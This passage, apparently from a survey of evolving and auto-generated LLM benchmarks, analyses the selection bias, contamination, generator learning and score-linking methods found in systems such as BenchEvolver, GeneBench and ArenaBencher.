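| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 97.8 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.7 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.7 | 27.5 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 12 points to 35. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on the medium seeds but about 25 points behind on LiveCodeBench-Plus. With 91 problems, the standard error of a score can be about 5 points, so the test doesn't reliably separate models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

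The selection rule also kept the scores down. *BenchEvolver* excludes any problem that these eight models solved in more than 75% of their combined attempts, so their average score could not have exceeded 75%. The rule does not limit the scores of later models.

The gains between successive models suggest that the added difficulty may not last long. GPT-5.5 scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 9.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash. If each new version gained 8 to 10 points, the best score would pass 90% after three or four versions. This is a rough projection from two pairs of models, and progress could slow as only the hardest problems remain. The problems are also public, so later models may train on them. A high score could then reflect better programming or memorised solutions, and researchers would again need new problems of the same difficulty to tell which.

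## Whether a model can learn the generator

A generator can produce more problems than any model could memorise, but it makes them all in the same few ways. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, describe a program with 44 kinds of reasoning task and more than $10^{15}$ possible problems for each. They conclude that a model cannot memorise the benchmark. This is true of the individual problems, but a model could still learn a method that solves every problem of one kind, just as one method of addition works for all of the more than $10^{15}$ pairs of eight-digit numbers.

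In EvolMathEval, a model could learn that a sentence calling a relationship "unclear" never affects the answer. In GeneBench, it could learn to skip library calls whose results the program ignores. It could also learn the solutions to the seed problems, which stay correct wherever the operators preserve the answer. Some of this is real skill, since a good programmer recognises unused code, but knowing that a statistics call is always harmless in one benchmark is of no use anywhere else.

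### Examples and fine-tuning on GeneBench

Chen and colleagues tested whether models could learn GeneBench's transformations from an example. For translation and for predicting inputs or outputs, they added another evolved version of the same program to the prompt and told the model that the two were equivalent. For repair, this would have given away the solution, so they used an evolved version of a similar program.

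They also fine-tuned two models, CodeLlama-13B-Instruct and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B-Base, on about 106,000 evolved programs. The table shows the average drop in score as a percentage of the score on the original programs.

| Models | No example | One example | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 35.2 | 41.0 | Not tested |
| The two fine-tuned models | 42 | 45 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 15.0 | Not tested |
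| o4-mini | 14.9 | 13.8 | Not tested |

The 41.0% and the 35.2% are comparable because they cover the same 13 models and use the same baseline. The average fall was larger with the example for 11 of the 13 models. The other two, GPT-4o and o4-mini, are among the strongest and lost less with the example than without it. The larger falls don't show that the transformations are hard to learn, because a long example may confuse a weak model whatever it contains. Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect by trying the example with the original programs.

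The 17% drop after fine-tuning isn't comparable with the 35.2%, because it covers only two models, which had lost 42% on average before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues present the 17% as evidence that GeneBench stays challenging, but they don't specify the baseline. If it is the same one used for the 42%, fine-tuning removed about 60% of the drop. If it is the fine-tuned models' own scores on the original programs, the 17% shows only that those models still do worse on evolved programs than on original ones.

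The fine-tuning data also came from the same 714 programs as the test. Chen and colleagues left out the versions in the finished benchmark but kept the others, an average of nearly 150 per program. The models could therefore have learned the operators, the answers to particular programs, or how to do the tasks. Leaving some programs out of the training data entirely would have ruled out memorised answers.

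### Training on BenchEvolver's problems

*BenchEvolver* includes a larger training experiment, with the open model gpt-oss-20b as both evolver and target. The seeds were 880 LiveCodeBench problems released before January 2025. BenchEvolver evolved only those that gpt-oss-20b had solved in five out of five attempts, and accepted a new problem only if the model solved it sometimes, but less often than the seed. This produced 586 problems from 404 seeds.

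Two reinforcement learning runs then trained the model on the seeds, two on the evolved problems, and two on both. The model attempted each problem 16 times. An attempt earned 1 if the program passed every test, 0 if it failed, and −0.1 if the answer contained no code. Training favoured attempts that scored above the average of the 16.

One test set contains 80 human-written contest problems from the hard part of LiveCodeBench v6, and another contains 96 from the easy part of LiveCodeBench-Pro. The third contains 35 problems that Gemini 3 Flash evolved from medium-difficulty v6 seeds. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

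| Test set | Before training | Seeds | Evolved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | 40.0 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | 64.6 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Evolved by Gemini 3 Flash | 30.45 | 33.66 | 38.22 | 37.32 |

The evolved problems helped more than the seeds on all three sets, even though there were fewer evolved problems, but the differences are small. *BenchEvolver* reports a 70.7% larger gain on v6 Hard with the mixture than with seeds alone, but that is only 3.6 points, or about three problems out of 80. The scores also come from whichever point in training gave the best average on that test set, which inflates all of them and makes small differences less reliable.

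The seeds were a weak comparison too. When a model solves a problem in all 16 attempts, every attempt's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it. At least 404 of the 880 seeds were problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved five times out of five. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns more from problems it sometimes fails than from ones it has mastered, but not that evolved problems are better for training than human-written ones of the same difficulty.

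### A learned generator or a learned skill

The rise from 30.45% to 38.22% on the problems evolved by Gemini 3 Flash may mean that the model became better at programming, which is what a test should measure. Or it may mean that the model learned the kind of problem BenchEvolver produces, such as a familiar question moved from a list to a tree. The test set came from a different evolver and different seeds, but from the same prompts and pipeline.

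The gains on human-written problems favour the first reading, since familiarity with BenchEvolver is little help there. Compared with training on seeds, training on evolved problems added 4.6 points on the evolved test set but only 2.5 and 1.0 on the other two, which gives the second reading some support. However, the difference amounts to only about one problem out of 35, and the evolved set was also the hardest of the three, so harder training problems may have mattered more there.

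To separate the two readings, researchers could train one copy of a model on the output of generator A and another on equally hard human-written problems. Both copies would then take two tests of equal difficulty, one made by generator A from new seeds and one from a source that shares none of A's operators. If the first copy gained only on A's problems, it learned the generator. If it gained equally on both tests, it learned the skill. For a given model,

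$$\text{effect of learning the generator}\approx\text{gain on new problems from A}-\text{gain on problems from elsewhere}$$

The second copy would show how much of this difference arises without any exposure to A.

Several studies have run parts of this experiment. Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 BeyondBench problems and tested them on new ones generated with a different random seed. GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 67.7% to 79.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.1% to 57.4%. They conclude that the models learned general methods, because none of the test problems were in the training data. But they did not test the models outside BeyondBench, and a model that had learned only the benchmark's 44 task types would also have improved.

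O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, came closer by testing a model on a rule left out of its training. Their generator changes the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways, for example by reversing the digits of every number, and the model has to work out the rule from examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the held-out rule changed the sign of the result, but by only 0.4 points for a rule about remainders, and it fell by 25.5 points for one that swaps two digits. Training on a single rule lowered accuracy on all the others. They fine-tuned the base version of the model but compared it with the version trained to follow instructions, which may account for some of the losses. The lack of consistent gains still suggests that the model mostly learned particular rules, not how to infer a new one.

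*OMEGA* (2025) trains a model with reinforcement learning on simple problems from a template, then tests it on new problems of the same difficulty and on harder ones. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 61 points at the same difficulty and 53 on harder puzzles, so most of what it learned carried over. On geometry, it gained 31 points at the same difficulty and 8 on harder problems. Other tests require the model to combine two skills it practised separately, or present problems where the method it practised is useless. An evolving benchmark could use this design by reserving problems produced by crossover or by its most inventive mutations for the test.

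The answer can also vary between benchmarks for the same model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's gain from training on new versions of MuSR problems did not carry over to a separate set of detective puzzles, where its accuracy stayed at about 28%. This is weak evidence against a general improvement, because guessing would give about 24% on those puzzles. By contrast, training on new versions of MBPP problems raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The researchers recommend also reporting a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

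### Generators built for training

A public generator can also supply training problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a set of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects, each with a program that checks answers. They built it for reinforcement learning as well as testing, because training needs many problems whose answers a computer can verify. *TRON* (2026) does the same for reasoning about images, with 520 generators.

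Training on Reasoning Gym often improved scores on other kinds of problem. Training on algorithmic tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. Training on the mathematical generators raised its score from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a published collection of problems not produced by the generators. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1 points on MATH after the same kind of training, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error. Part of the larger gains could come from learning to format answers so that the grader can read them, since the training also rewarded correct formatting.

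Training on a generator can teach a model skills that are useful elsewhere, but the generator is then no longer a neutral test of that model. A model that has practised on a generator has an advantage over one that has not, even if no problem ever repeats. Stojanovski and colleagues write that endless generation removes concerns about memorisation, but it does not remove this advantage. An evaluator who doesn't know what a developer trained on cannot tell how much of a model's lead comes from practice.

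One way to reduce this advantage is to broaden the generator. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes generators that create random planning problems and logical formulas instead of filling in templates, and reports that models need many more examples to learn them. But the paper has no reinforcement-learning results, so it doesn't measure how much the variety reduces the advantage.

### Defences and their costs

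The simplest defence is to generate the test after the model's training has ended. This rules out copying from the test, but not practice on earlier output from the same generator. Srivastava and colleagues created this situation with their two random seeds, and their five models gained 12 to 22 points.

Each new test also needs its own validity checks, and older models have to take it for their scores to remain comparable. This takes little work when a program makes the problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was never more than 2.9 points across five versions of the MatheMagic test made with different random seeds. When a language model evolves the problems, every version needs new checks by solvers and preferably by people, and its average difficulty may not match that of the last version.

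Keeping the seeds and operators private makes practice harder, but developers may be able to infer them from the published problems. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a generator that imitates all 400 public training tasks of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about patterns on coloured grids. It was designed to extend the original set as faithfully as possible, and one application was to test entries in a programming competition. A developer could use the same approach to make training data. A benchmark can avoid this by keeping its problems private too, but then outsiders can't look for wrong answers, which is a serious loss when generators let faulty problems through. Testing a model through its developer's servers also sends the developer the problems. A compromise is to publish each set once a new one has replaced it.

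Changing the operators is a more direct defence. If models learn particular rules as narrowly as O'Brien and colleagues found, practice on the old operators will help little with new ones. But new operators can change the difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B scored 99.6% on one of MatheMagic's rules and 43.6% on another, even with the rule stated in the prompt. If scores fall after such a change, models may have learned the old operators, or the new ones may be harder. To tell which, the evaluator also needs to test models that never trained on the old operators. Hand-designed operators like GeneBench's also take weeks of work.

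Using an evolver from a different developer addresses the narrower risk that a model does unusually well on problems it helped to write. The evidence is mixed. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to keep problems they could understand, and that this contributed to their high scores. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests of secure programming, found no systematic advantage. It compared two sets of problems written by different groups of models, with a third group that had written neither as a control. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The *AutoBaxBuilder* evidence is stronger because of the control group, though it covers only one kind of task. Excluding a developer's models can mean giving up the best available evolver, and the replacement may write easier or less reliable problems.

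### Recent human-written problems

The main alternative is to collect problems that people wrote after a model's training ended, as LiveCodeBench does with programming contests. These problems come from many authors with no shared list of operators, so the model has no single generator to learn. Contest organisers have usually checked the problems too.

The supply of new problems is limited, though, and someone has to keep collecting them. An AIME paper has only 15 problems, and even a score on 30 problems has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues add that software projects started after a model's training date tend to be young and simple, so selecting by date can make a coding benchmark easier. Contest organisers also don't set the difficulty with language models in mind, and LiveCodeBench has become saturated despite regular additions of new problems.

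A recent problem can also reuse an old idea. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier a CodeForces problem was, the more likely Olmo 3's training data was to contain another problem with the same solution. And if the model can search the web, a recent date stops protecting a benchmark soon after publication. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, web search raised GPT-5's score on the 2025 AIME from 68.4% to 85.7%, but added at most 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hardest tasks, whose answers nobody had published.

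Evolved problems and recent contest problems are most useful together. An evolving benchmark can supply many hard problems, and a smaller set of recent contest problems can serve as the outside test in the formula above. If a new model gains 20 points on the evolved problems and 5 on equally hard contest problems, its developer may have trained on the generator or something like it. This comparison would need pooled results from several contests, because a 15-point gap is less than two standard errors on a set of 30 problems.

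## What many rounds of selection do to a benchmark

In every round, a generator keeps the problems that its target models fail and drops the rest. Faulty problems accumulate under this rule unless a check removes them, but the rule distorts a benchmark even when every problem is valid. Some problems survive only because the models failed them by chance, and others because they hit a weakness peculiar to the target models or test a different skill from the seed problems.

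### Problems that look hard by chance

Consider a model that solves a certain problem 80% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in at most two of four independent attempts is

$$1-0.8^4-4\times0.8^3\times0.2\approx0.18$$

A generator that keeps every problem with at least two failures will therefore keep this one 18% of the time. When it does, the measured pass rate averages 46%.

The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many offspring really are harder. Suppose a generator produces 100 offspring from seeds that the model solves 80% of the time. Ninety are no harder than their seeds, and the model solves the other ten 40% of the time. The generator keeps about 16 of the ninety and 8 of the ten, so two-thirds of the problems it keeps are no harder than their seeds. The measured pass rate on the kept problems is 41%, but it would be 67% on new attempts, so only 13 points of the apparent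 39-point fall are real.

Repeated tries make this worse. Even if no mutation made a problem harder, a generator with four tries at each seed would find an apparent success for 55% of the seeds, and one with ten tries for 86%. Giving the model more attempts at each problem makes these false successes much rarer. With 16 attempts, the model gets at most half of them right only 0.7% of the time.

Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), which evolves AI agents' skills instead of problems, gave agents three attempts at each task. Depending on the round, results were mixed on 7% to 21% of the tasks in one benchmark and on 16% to 53% in another. Yet 37 of the 45 other systems in its survey make only one attempt per task.

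### Measuring the finished set again

Researchers can remove the effect of luck by running the same models again on both seeds and offspring after selection ends, and reporting only the new results. If they then drop more problems because of those results, the bias returns.

New attempts don't remove the effect of a weakness that the target models really have. If a target model mishandles dates, it will keep failing problems about dates, and the benchmark will look harder than it is for other models. Only testing held-out models can reveal this. In BenchEvolver's tests on medium-difficulty seeds, the two target models lost an average of 29 points and the six held-out models lost 26, so most of the added difficulty was not specific to the targets, as on the hard seeds.

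*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against the same mistake in agent development, where the tasks used to select an agent are often also used for its final score. LiveCodeBench-Plus has a version of this problem, because the 5% and 75% limits on its evolved problems are based on the same eight models whose scores it reports.

The eight models solved an average of 55% of the 90 evolved problems but only 46% of LiveCodeBench-Plus, although no problem was made harder between the two measurements. The pass-rate limits and a quality rating removed 26 evolved problems, and 27 unchanged LiveCodeBench problems were added because the same models solved them at most 75% of the time. Luck probably explains little of the difference, so most of it must come from leaving out problems that these models found easy. If each model made four attempts, every problem had 32 attempts in total,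 and chance would typically move a problem's pass rate of 80% by about 7 points.

The lower limit can also hide the best model's lead. If GPT-5.5 solved a problem once in four attempts and no other model solved it, the combined pass rate would be 3%, and the problem would be dropped. LiveCodeBench-Plus is therefore a fairer test of models outside the original eight.

### Choosing the target models

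An average pass rate of 50% across two models can mean that both solve a problem half the time, or that one always solves it and the other never does. If one target model is weaker than the rest, a generator can lower the average by finding problems that only this model fails. *BenchEvolver* gives this reason for leaving Claude models out of the target panel. The Claude models scored slightly worse than the other candidates on the seed benchmarks, and the search might have settled on failures specific to Claude.

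The same risk remains for the GPT and Gemini models in the panel. The final comparison of eight models includes no Claude model, so it gives no evidence of how hard the problems are for Claude.

Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, spread the selection over more models. Their system updates each question in an existing benchmark as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that the question tests.
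2. It writes five new versions with answers, and checks that each answer is correct and the ability is unchanged.
3. Three models from a pool of six attempt each version. The system averages their losses, which are higher when a model does worse.
4. The three versions with the highest average loss become examples in the prompt for the next round.
5. After three rounds, the version with the highest loss replaces the original question.

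The system gives priority to models it has used less often, so all six have about the same influence. On GSM8K, the pool's average accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. When only one model judged the candidates in each round, accuracy fell only to 47%. This fits the idea that problems chosen because one model gets them wrong are less reliably hard for other models.

However, Liu and colleagues tested the new questions only on the same six models. With three judges instead of one, more of the tested models had helped to choose each question, which could also explain the larger fall. One way to check is to score each model only on questions where it played no part in any of the three rounds, so that its own influence cannot affect its score. If the draws are roughly independent, this leaves about an eighth of the questions for each model.

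Their two main measures of quality also conflict. Separability is the average distance between a model's accuracy $a_k$ and the mean accuracy $\bar a$ of all $K$ models. Fairness measures how evenly the failures are spread, but each model's share of failures is simply $1-a_k$, so the two measures always add up to 1:

$$\text{Separability}=\frac1K\sum_k|a_k-\bar a|,\qquad \text{Fairness}=1-\text{Separability}$$

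No update can improve both separability and fairness. With three judges, separability on GSM8K fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points while fairness rose from 84.8% to 87.8%. Separability also fell on the other two benchmarks, although the paper's abstract lists better separability among its results. Selecting for failures that models share avoids singling out one model, but a problem that every model fails doesn't distinguish between them.

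### Whether progress stalls

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied a related process in which people look for a model's errors and the model trains on them. In their mathematical model, each new classifier trains on an equal mix of the original cases and the errors of every earlier classifier, and may get up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that mix wrong. The classifiers then vote on each answer.

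Three rounds help a great deal. The calculation is simplest when the original cases are also the ones that matter in the end:

- The first classifier errs on at most $\varepsilon$ of the cases.
- Half of the second classifier's training mix consists of the first one's errors. An overall error rate of $\varepsilon$ allows at most $2\varepsilon$ on either half, so the first two classifiers err together on at most $\varepsilon\times2\varepsilon=2\varepsilon^2$ of the cases.
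- The third classifier's mix has three equal parts, and it may err on at most $3\varepsilon$ of each. It shares at most $3\varepsilon^2$ with the first classifier and $2\varepsilon\times3\varepsilon=6\varepsilon^2$ with the second.

The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers err on the same case, which happens in at most a fraction $11\varepsilon^2$ of cases. If each classifier has an error rate of $\varepsilon = 1\%$ on its training mix, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

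Further rounds do not improve the guarantee, because the cases from each earlier round become a smaller part of the mix. If the mix has 100 equal parts, a classifier with an error rate of 1% could get one part entirely wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some sets of cases the error can stay at the order of $\varepsilon^2$ however many rounds follow, even with unequal weights. A more complex design, which combines models from several such sequences and starts another sequence from the result, reaches the order of $\varepsilon^3$ but takes much more organising.

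This theory differs from automatic benchmark generation in three of its assumptions. It assumes that the model retrains after every round, whereas the target models of BenchEvolver and similar systems stay the same. It also assumes that people find errors within a fixed set of cases, but a generator writes problems that may lie far outside the seed benchmark. Finally, the theory aims for a model with few errors, while a benchmark generator aims for a test that distinguishes models. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a benchmark generator will stall after three rounds. The theory is closer to the training loop that *BenchEvolver* proposes as future work, in which a model trains on evolved problems and then evolves the next set. That loop has run only once so far.

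The problem with wrong labels described in the theory applies to both. If 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, about half the apparent errors of a model with a true error rate of 1% come from wrong recorded answers. When the model's true error rate falls to 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. As target models improve, a generator that searches for failures will find a growing share of bad problems unless its checks improve too.

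An experiment with people gave a more hopeful result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which paid workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, and a model had to decide whether the paragraph implied the statement. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model if other workers confirmed the correct answer. The model trained on the new data after every round. A second group wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote without seeing any model.

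Over the first four rounds, the third group's data produced the best models. After 20 rounds, on a test that experts had written independently, models trained on the first group's data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on the third group's. Stopping after three or four rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion. The theorem concerns what is guaranteed in the worst case, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. The experiment also covered a narrow task, with about 690 confirmed statements per paragraph, and Wallace and colleagues stopped when scores on their validation data began to level off.

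### When the problems test a different skill

A fitness function based on failure scores all failures the same, whatever their cause. If a strict output format causes more failures than a deeper mathematical idea does, selection favours the format. Suppose 10% of the problems initially have a strict format, and 60% of these survive each round, compared with 40% of the others. The share with a strict format reaches 46% after five rounds and 86% after ten, even if no mutation adds a format rule.

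MetaBench-Harness shows how large such a change can be. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 list the abilities and techniques that the seeds and the evolved problems require. On a sample, people agreed with about 96% of its judgements about abilities. The table shows the percentage of problems that have each requirement.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Seeds | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Keeping track of many cases | 30 | 100 |
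| Mathematics | Exact arithmetic with whole numbers | 77 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Deriving a formula for the answer | 63 | 0 |
| Coding | Searching for an object that meets given conditions | 20 | 90 |
| Coding | Keeping a program within its time limits | 73 | 0 |

Stricter format rules are part of this change too. For example, 70% of the evolved mathematics problems require an answer in JSON, a data format for computer programs. The mathematics set may also have become narrower. About 80% of its problems involve arrangements to which nothing more can be added, an idea found in one of the seeds, a problem about placing chips on a grid. A model could therefore do worse on the evolved problems because it loses track of cases or breaks a format rule, even if it is no worse at the algebra and geometry in the original competition.

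The line of coding tasks that began with constructing a list of numbers had become a code audit by the fifth round. The seed required designing an algorithm and doing exact arithmetic, while the new task required finding a flaw in a checking program. Auditing code is a useful skill and reasonable to benchmark, but a lower score on the new task than on the seed doesn't measure how much harder the original kind of programming has become.

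*Make Benchmarks Live Again*, which describes a system called SEB, argues that making a benchmark harder doesn't make it better if the difficulty comes from abilities the original was never meant to measure. SEB therefore has to preserve its seed benchmark's subject and list of skills. Within those limits, it looks for failures, biases and shortcuts in current models, including faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and builds new problems around them. The versions evolved from the 2025 AIME and HumanEval separated weak, medium and strong models more clearly than the originals.

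How well this constraint works depends on how detailed the list of skills is. About 90% of MetaBench-Harness's evolved mathematics problems still require mathematical reasoning, so they might satisfy a list that names only broad subjects. But a very detailed list may exclude every change that would challenge a model that has mastered the listed skills. In that case, the benchmark should stay saturated, and a test of other skills should be given a different name.

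ArenaBencher is also meant to preserve the ability each question tests. Human reviewers judged that 95 of 100 updated GSM8K questions still tested the original ability. In one failure, the updated question required division as well as the original multiplication and subtraction, and left out information needed to solve it. Stronger selection also seems to cause more change. On all three benchmarks, the share of questions that the automatic judge rated as keeping their original purpose was about 2 to 3 percentage points lower with three feedback models than with one.

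Stopping evolution early limits the damage. Wang and colleagues stop EvolMathEval's evolution before the problems get too wordy. They found that two generations were enough to make the problems much harder.

### Comparing one release with the next

Developers of an evolving benchmark can't tell whether models are improving just by comparing scores across releases, because the problems change too. For example, scores could fall from 60% on the first release to 50% on the second even if the models had improved.

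*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score depends on how a benchmark's problems are spread over levels of difficulty. In the next example, two models keep the same abilities, but the share of easy problems falls from 80% in the benchmark's first release to 50% in its second.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | First release | Second release |
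|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Y | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |

Both scores fall and Y overtakes X, although neither model got worse. Selecting only the hardest problems can also leave gaps elsewhere on the difficulty scale. If a model improves only within such a gap, its score doesn't change, however many attempts it makes. Sun and colleagues had a model rewrite problems to fill the gaps instead of making the problems as hard as possible. Adding three problems to a benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

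One way to keep releases comparable is to keep the mix of problems the same. *MMBench-Live*, a benchmark for models that interpret images, does this by matching each update to patterns in the original. This approach suits replacing leaked problems, but not making a benchmark harder once models have mastered it.

A more flexible method is to include some of the same problems, called anchors, in both releases. A simple statistical model then connects the scores. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each problem a difficulty $b$, and assumes that the chance $P$ of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

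$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-b$$

Suppose model A took only the first release, model B took only the second, and both answered the anchors. For simplicity, the problems in each column of the table are equally difficult.

| Model | First release | Second release | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Not tested | 50% |
| B | Not tested | 50% | 70% |

The anchors show how far apart the models are:

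$$\theta_B-\theta_A=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}\approx0.85$$

Adding 0.85 to A's value on the first release gives $\ln(0.6/0.4)+0.85\approx1.25$, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 78% for B on that release. By the same method, A would have scored about 30% on the second. B is therefore the better model despite its lower score. With 100 anchors, chance variation on the anchors alone would give the 78% estimate a 95% range of roughly 66% to 86%.

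If the anchors had leaked into B's training data, and B would have solved only 50% of them without the leak, the two models would be equally able, and B's true equivalent on the first release would be 60%, not 78%. The error also affects other models, because the calculation makes the second release look harder than it is. A third model that never saw the anchors and scored 50% on the second release would also get credit for 78%. Newer models have had more chance to train on published anchors, so leaks will usually exaggerate progress. Private anchors reduce this risk, but more developers may see them as more models take the test.

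A model that takes both releases can link them instead. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational testers can connect two tests through shared questions or through people who took both. Developers can easily run an old model on a new release, which it cannot have seen in training. If A actually scored 30% on the second release, that alone would show how much harder the release is. But if A had trained on the first release, its score on that release would be too high, and the second would again look harder than it is.

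This method also requires the old model to stay available and unchanged. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses models such as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to connect test items from 2024 to 2026. It counts each update released under the same name as a new version.

One or two shared models are not enough in practice, because a new release may stretch the scale as well as shift it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared two versions of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, and found that a constant shift on a logarithmic scale did not convert one version's results into the other's. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, even under favourable assumptions about noise. These systems should cover a wide range of scores and come from different model families.

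A generator can also place new problems on the old scale as it makes them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that starts with a bank of anchor problems of known difficulty. When a model is too strong or too weak for them, the system searches for problems that the model solves about half the time. A separate reference panel of models then attempts these problems to establish their difficulty. The tested model's results guided the search, so estimating difficulty from them alone would bring back the selection bias.

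All these methods assume that the problems test the same ability. If the anchors test algebra and the new release mostly tests bookkeeping, a model can improve at one without improving at the other, and no single adjustment for difficulty will make the two scores comparable. Reporting a separate score for each skill is then more informative.
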